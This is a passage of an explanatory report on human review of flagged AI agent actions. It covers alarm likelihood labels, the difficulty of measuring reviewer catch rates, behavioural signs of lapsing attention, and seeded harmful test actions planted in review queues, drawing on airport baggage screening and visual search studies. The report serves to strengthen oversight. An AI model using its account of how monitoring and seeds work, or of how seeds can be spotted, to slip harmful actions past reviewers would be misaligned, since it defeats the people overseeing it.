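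The experiment on salting roads supports this approach, because stating the probability of freezing helped people more than reducing false alarms did. Its participants judged weather forecasts, not computer commands, so the benefit for people reviewing agents could be larger or smaller. In the hospital study, nurses responded much faster to alarms for lethal heart rhythms than to other alarms, which suggests that people use distinctions between alarms at work. But those alarms also signaled greater danger, so the study can't isolate the effect of likelihood.

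An alarm's urgency is how quickly someone must respond if it is real, which is separate from how likely it is to be real. When Bliss varied the urgency of alarms, response rates changed only modestly. A flag on a command that could wipe a database might therefore need to state both how bad the result could be and how likely it is.

The main difficulty is estimating the likelihoods accurately, because agents' uncertainty scores are unreliable. A developer would also need many harmful cases to check the labels, and the medium group has only about three a week.

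A "low" label also gives reviewers a reason to approve an action without reading it. If they did this with the whole lowest group, they would miss its 1.5 harmful actions a week. The middle threshold wouldn't have flagged those actions either, so the result would be no worse than using that threshold unless the 901 extra flags distracted reviewers from the other 108. To avoid that distraction, the system could let low-likelihood actions run if they can be undone, and list them for someone to read later.

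## Testing whether reviewers are still paying attention

Companies can record what their reviewers approve and reject, but they can't calculate the reviewer catch rate from these records. In the earlier example, a reviewer stopped 12 of the 16 harmful actions among a week's flags. The other four appear in the log as approvals, just like nearly 500 harmless actions. Some may be discovered when something breaks, but others never will be. If a colleague carefully rechecked 100 randomly chosen approvals, the sample would contain, on average, less than one of the four.

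*When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people who check identity documents, notes that screeners in real security work can't get feedback on every decision, because a human screener is only needed when the right answer isn't already known.

Harmful actions are also too rare to give a reliable catch rate. If two of a week's 200 flags are harmful, that week's catch rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, even if the company later learns exactly which flags were harmful.

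### What approval rates and decision times reveal

Careful and careless reviewers can both have a high approval rate, as with Claude Code's permission prompts. The override rate, the share of actions a reviewer rejects, doesn't distinguish between them either.

These rates give a fairly good estimate of how often a reviewer rejects harmless actions, because nearly all flags are harmless. If a reviewer rejected 10% of the 515 flags, they must have rejected between about 7% and 10% of the harmless ones, but their catch rate could be anything from zero to 100%.

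Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for changes in reviewers' behavior over time. Reviewers may be losing attention if they disagree with the agent less often, or if they decide faster while approving actions at the same rate. Other warning signs are that they spend no more time on complicated actions than on simple ones, or have stopped asking for more information about higher-stakes actions.

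Any of these changes is a reason to investigate, but they can all have innocent explanations. For example, rejections also fall when an agent improves. Very short decision times are more informative, since nobody can read a 200-line script in two seconds, but a faster reviewer isn't always a worse one. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes a field study in which airport screeners got faster during a session. When they had few images per minute, they still found as many threats as before.

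Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people try to score well on it. A reviewer who knows that the system times decisions can wait ten seconds before clicking.

### How to build and insert a test case

A more direct method is to use *seeded test cases*, or seeds, which are known harmful actions that a company places in the review queue to see whether the reviewer stops them. The company never executes these actions. Anthropic's swapped permission prompt was a seed. Mitchell and colleagues call seeds canaries. Airports have long used a similar method called threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag.

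To test how well a reviewer catches dangerous deletions, a company could take an old flag on a harmless deletion and change the folder to one that the payroll program still reads. A colleague should then confirm that the deletion would do damage and that the reviewer could find this out with the tools available. Otherwise a miss might only show that the reviewer lacked the evidence.

The system shows the seed at a random time, in the usual format and with a believable history of earlier steps. The seed should have no connection to the software that runs commands, so that approving it has no effect. If the seed temporarily replaces a real request, the reviewer has to decide on the real request afterwards. Airport screeners likewise have to look at the bag again without the fictional item.

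A seed counts as a catch if the reviewer rejects it and as a miss if the reviewer approves it. The company should leave seeds out when it calculates the precision of its flags or trains the detector, because including them would make harmful actions look more common than they are.

Reviewers should know in advance that the queue contains seeds, and the system should tell them immediately after each one whether they caught it. Telling them the outcome of every case may do harm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one, and this shift was larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial. If two of 200 flagged actions were harmful, a reviewer who received feedback on every case would be told 198 times that an action was harmless.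 The evidence comes mostly from comparing different studies, and small studies reported the largest shifts, so some weaker results may not have been published.

### Seeds as a measurement

The number of seeds a company needs depends on how precise an estimate it wants. For a catch rate *c* and a margin of error *m*, at 95% confidence, the approximate number is

*n* = 1.96² × *c* × (1 − *c*) / *m*²

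Estimating a catch rate near 50% with a margin of error of 10 percentage points takes about 96 seeds. The table shows the margin for other numbers of seeds and how long one reviewer would take to see them.

| Seeds | Margin of error at a 50% catch rate | Time needed at 20 seeds a week |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 points | 1 week |
| 50 | 14 points | 2.5 weeks |
| 96 | 10 points | 5 weeks |
| 384 | 5 points | 19 weeks |

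A company can estimate a team's average catch rate much sooner than any one reviewer's by pooling the results of planted test actions across the team. Anthropic showed each of its 1,053 testers only one dangerous command, which was enough to estimate their average catch rate to within about two percentage points but revealed almost nothing about any one tester.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed seed could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But a reviewer with a steady catch rate of 75% who gets five seeds a day will miss at least one on about three days in four. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 50%, a company would need about 55 seeds before the change and 55 after it. Seeds are therefore better for detecting a decline over weeks than a lapse in a single afternoon.

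In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied how well such scores work in practice. They analyzed about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added these threats to 2.9% of bags. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. They consider a reliability of 0.7 enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the screener.

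Scoring screeners with a reliability of 0.7 required showing each of them 93 fictional threats in the first half-year and 189 in the last. More were needed later because average scores had risen, and with most screeners doing well, it was harder to tell them apart. A reliability of 0.8 in the last half-year would have required 324 per screener, but 82% of screeners had seen fewer than that.

High scores on fictional threats are useful only if they predict performance on real ones. The researchers compared these scores with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who found more of the fictional threats also did better in the covert tests. The average covert-test result was 79%. For a screener at that level, a fictional-threat score one standard deviation higher would correspond to a result of about 85%. An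 earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

Screeners still found a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items. A company should therefore use scores on seeds to compare reviewers or track one reviewer over time, and expect the catch rate for real harmful actions to be lower. There seems to be no comparable study of people who review agents.

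### Seeds as a treatment

Seeds can also help reviewers catch real cases, because they make harmful actions seem more common, which counteracts the prevalence effect. Suppose a reviewer gets 200 flags a week, two of them harmful, and the company adds 20 seeds. The table gives results from the earlier signal detection formula for a reviewer with a *d′* of 2 who weighs misses and false alarms equally and can't tell seeds from real flags.

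| | Without seeds | With 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to decide | 200 | 220 |
| Cases worth stopping | 2 (1%) | 22 (10%) |
| Predicted catch rate | 10% | 46% |
| Harmless actions wrongly rejected, of 198 | 0.1 | 3.5 |

The reviewer rejects doubtful actions more readily but is no better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, and the real flags still have a precision of 1%. Rejecting more readily is worthwhile if missing a harmful action is far worse than rejecting a harmless one.

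Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found a similar effect in an experiment with simulated baggage scans. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), participants searched 1,000 images without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. The researchers interspersed 10 bursts of 40 images with feedback, in which half of the images contained a target. Participants then missed no more of the rare targets than of the frequent ones, but they raised more false alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one of seven approaches in the 2007 study that helped people find rare targets. Forcing people to respond more slowly was among those that failed.

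In later experiments with baggage screeners and with specialists who check cell samples for cervical cancer, bursts also improved people's ability to tell targets from other items. But Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, which is a reason to spread seeds evenly.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that each contained a T helped about as much when they were scattered among the others as when they were shown in one block.

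The benefit depended on the type of target. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every seed contained the same letter, they found more of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that participants looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often in seeds, which may explain the result. If agent review works the same way, seeds will mainly help reviewers catch the kinds of harm that the seeds contain.

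In a fourth experiment, seeds helped even without feedback, so they probably worked mostly by making targets seem more common. Just telling reviewers how common harmful actions are may not be enough. In a laboratory study that Buser describes, professional screeners knew in advance what share of bags contained threats, but adjusted to it only after screening for a while.

### What can go wrong with seeds

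Reviewers may learn to recognize seeded cases. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes fictional items that seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle among neatly packed belongings. Screeners at one airport thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. A seeded command might similarly refer to a folder that doesn't fit the project. Reviewers who spot such signs will score well without getting any better at catching real cases.

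Repeating the same seeds causes a similar problem. In the airport data, scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had just learned to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. The researchers recommend replacing more of them, especially the easy ones, when the average score approaches 90%.

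Screeners may also assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them that the suspicious object isn't a test. For agent actions, the system should keep a rejected action blocked after telling the reviewer that it was not a seed.

Seeds take time from real cases too. With 20 seeds added to 200 flags and no extra hours, each case gets 9% less time. If the company pays for extra time at $100 a check, the seeds cost $2,000 a week. With two harmful actions a week and $50,000 at stake in each, seeding saves more than it costs if it raises the catch rate by more than two percentage points. The increase in the table is far larger, but it comes from a model. No published study seems to have measured whether regular seeding raises the catch rate of people who review agents.

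False rejections are another drawback. Chen and Howe tested seeds as an alternative to having two people read every mammogram. Their participants, who weren't radiologists, looked for faint letters or disks in noisy images. In one arrangement, two people viewed each image, and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person viewed each image and spent the time saved on extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%.

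The seeds shifted people's judgments even though participants knew exactly why the researchers had added them. People found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was only weak evidence that they became better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial. With only seven pairs of initial viewers in each experiment, the researchers could have missed a moderate improvement.

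A company that rewards reviewers for catching seeds, the bad actions planted to test them, will encourage false rejections, since a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. It should therefore report the seed score together with the share of ordinary flags that the reviewer rejects.

### Breaks, workload and second reviewers

European Union rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, after which screeners take a break or move to another task. According to Buser, the limit probably comes from laboratory studies of vigilance, not from studies of baggage screening.

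In Buser's laboratory study, 71 professional screeners worked for an hour, either without stopping or with a 10-minute break every 20 minutes. Their ability to detect threats didn't decline, and breaks didn't affect it, although screeners without breaks reported more distress. At least one image in eight contained a threat, so the study doesn't show what happens when threats are very rare.

In the four-month field study, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time. They found fewer fictional threats later in a session only when they had many images per minute. This suggests that limiting the pace of work matters more than limiting its length. But screeners could stop when they felt tired, and did so after about 35 minutes on average, which may have hidden a decline. The result applies best to reviewers of agent actions who are clearing a backlog quickly.

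Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and sharing long shifts among several people. They also want companies to drop productivity targets that discourage careful review, and to choose reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. These ideas are sensible, but the paper's evidence for them comes from research on other kinds of work, not from experiments on people reviewing agents.

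*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, warns of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". It mainly covers how agents interact with each other, so it is more useful for deciding which controls a system needs than for predicting how a reviewer will perform.

The evidence is mixed on whether adding a second reviewer helps. Two people who each catch 75% of harmful actions would together catch 94% if either could stop an action and their misses were unrelated. But using pairs of searchers also failed in the 2007 study, and Chen and Howe explain that when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, however, cites a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets than single readers.

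It also cites an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for a different type. A company could try this by having one reviewer check flags for destructive commands and another for leaks of private data. Each reviewer would then be looking for something even rarer, so the company should use seeds of both types to test whether this works.
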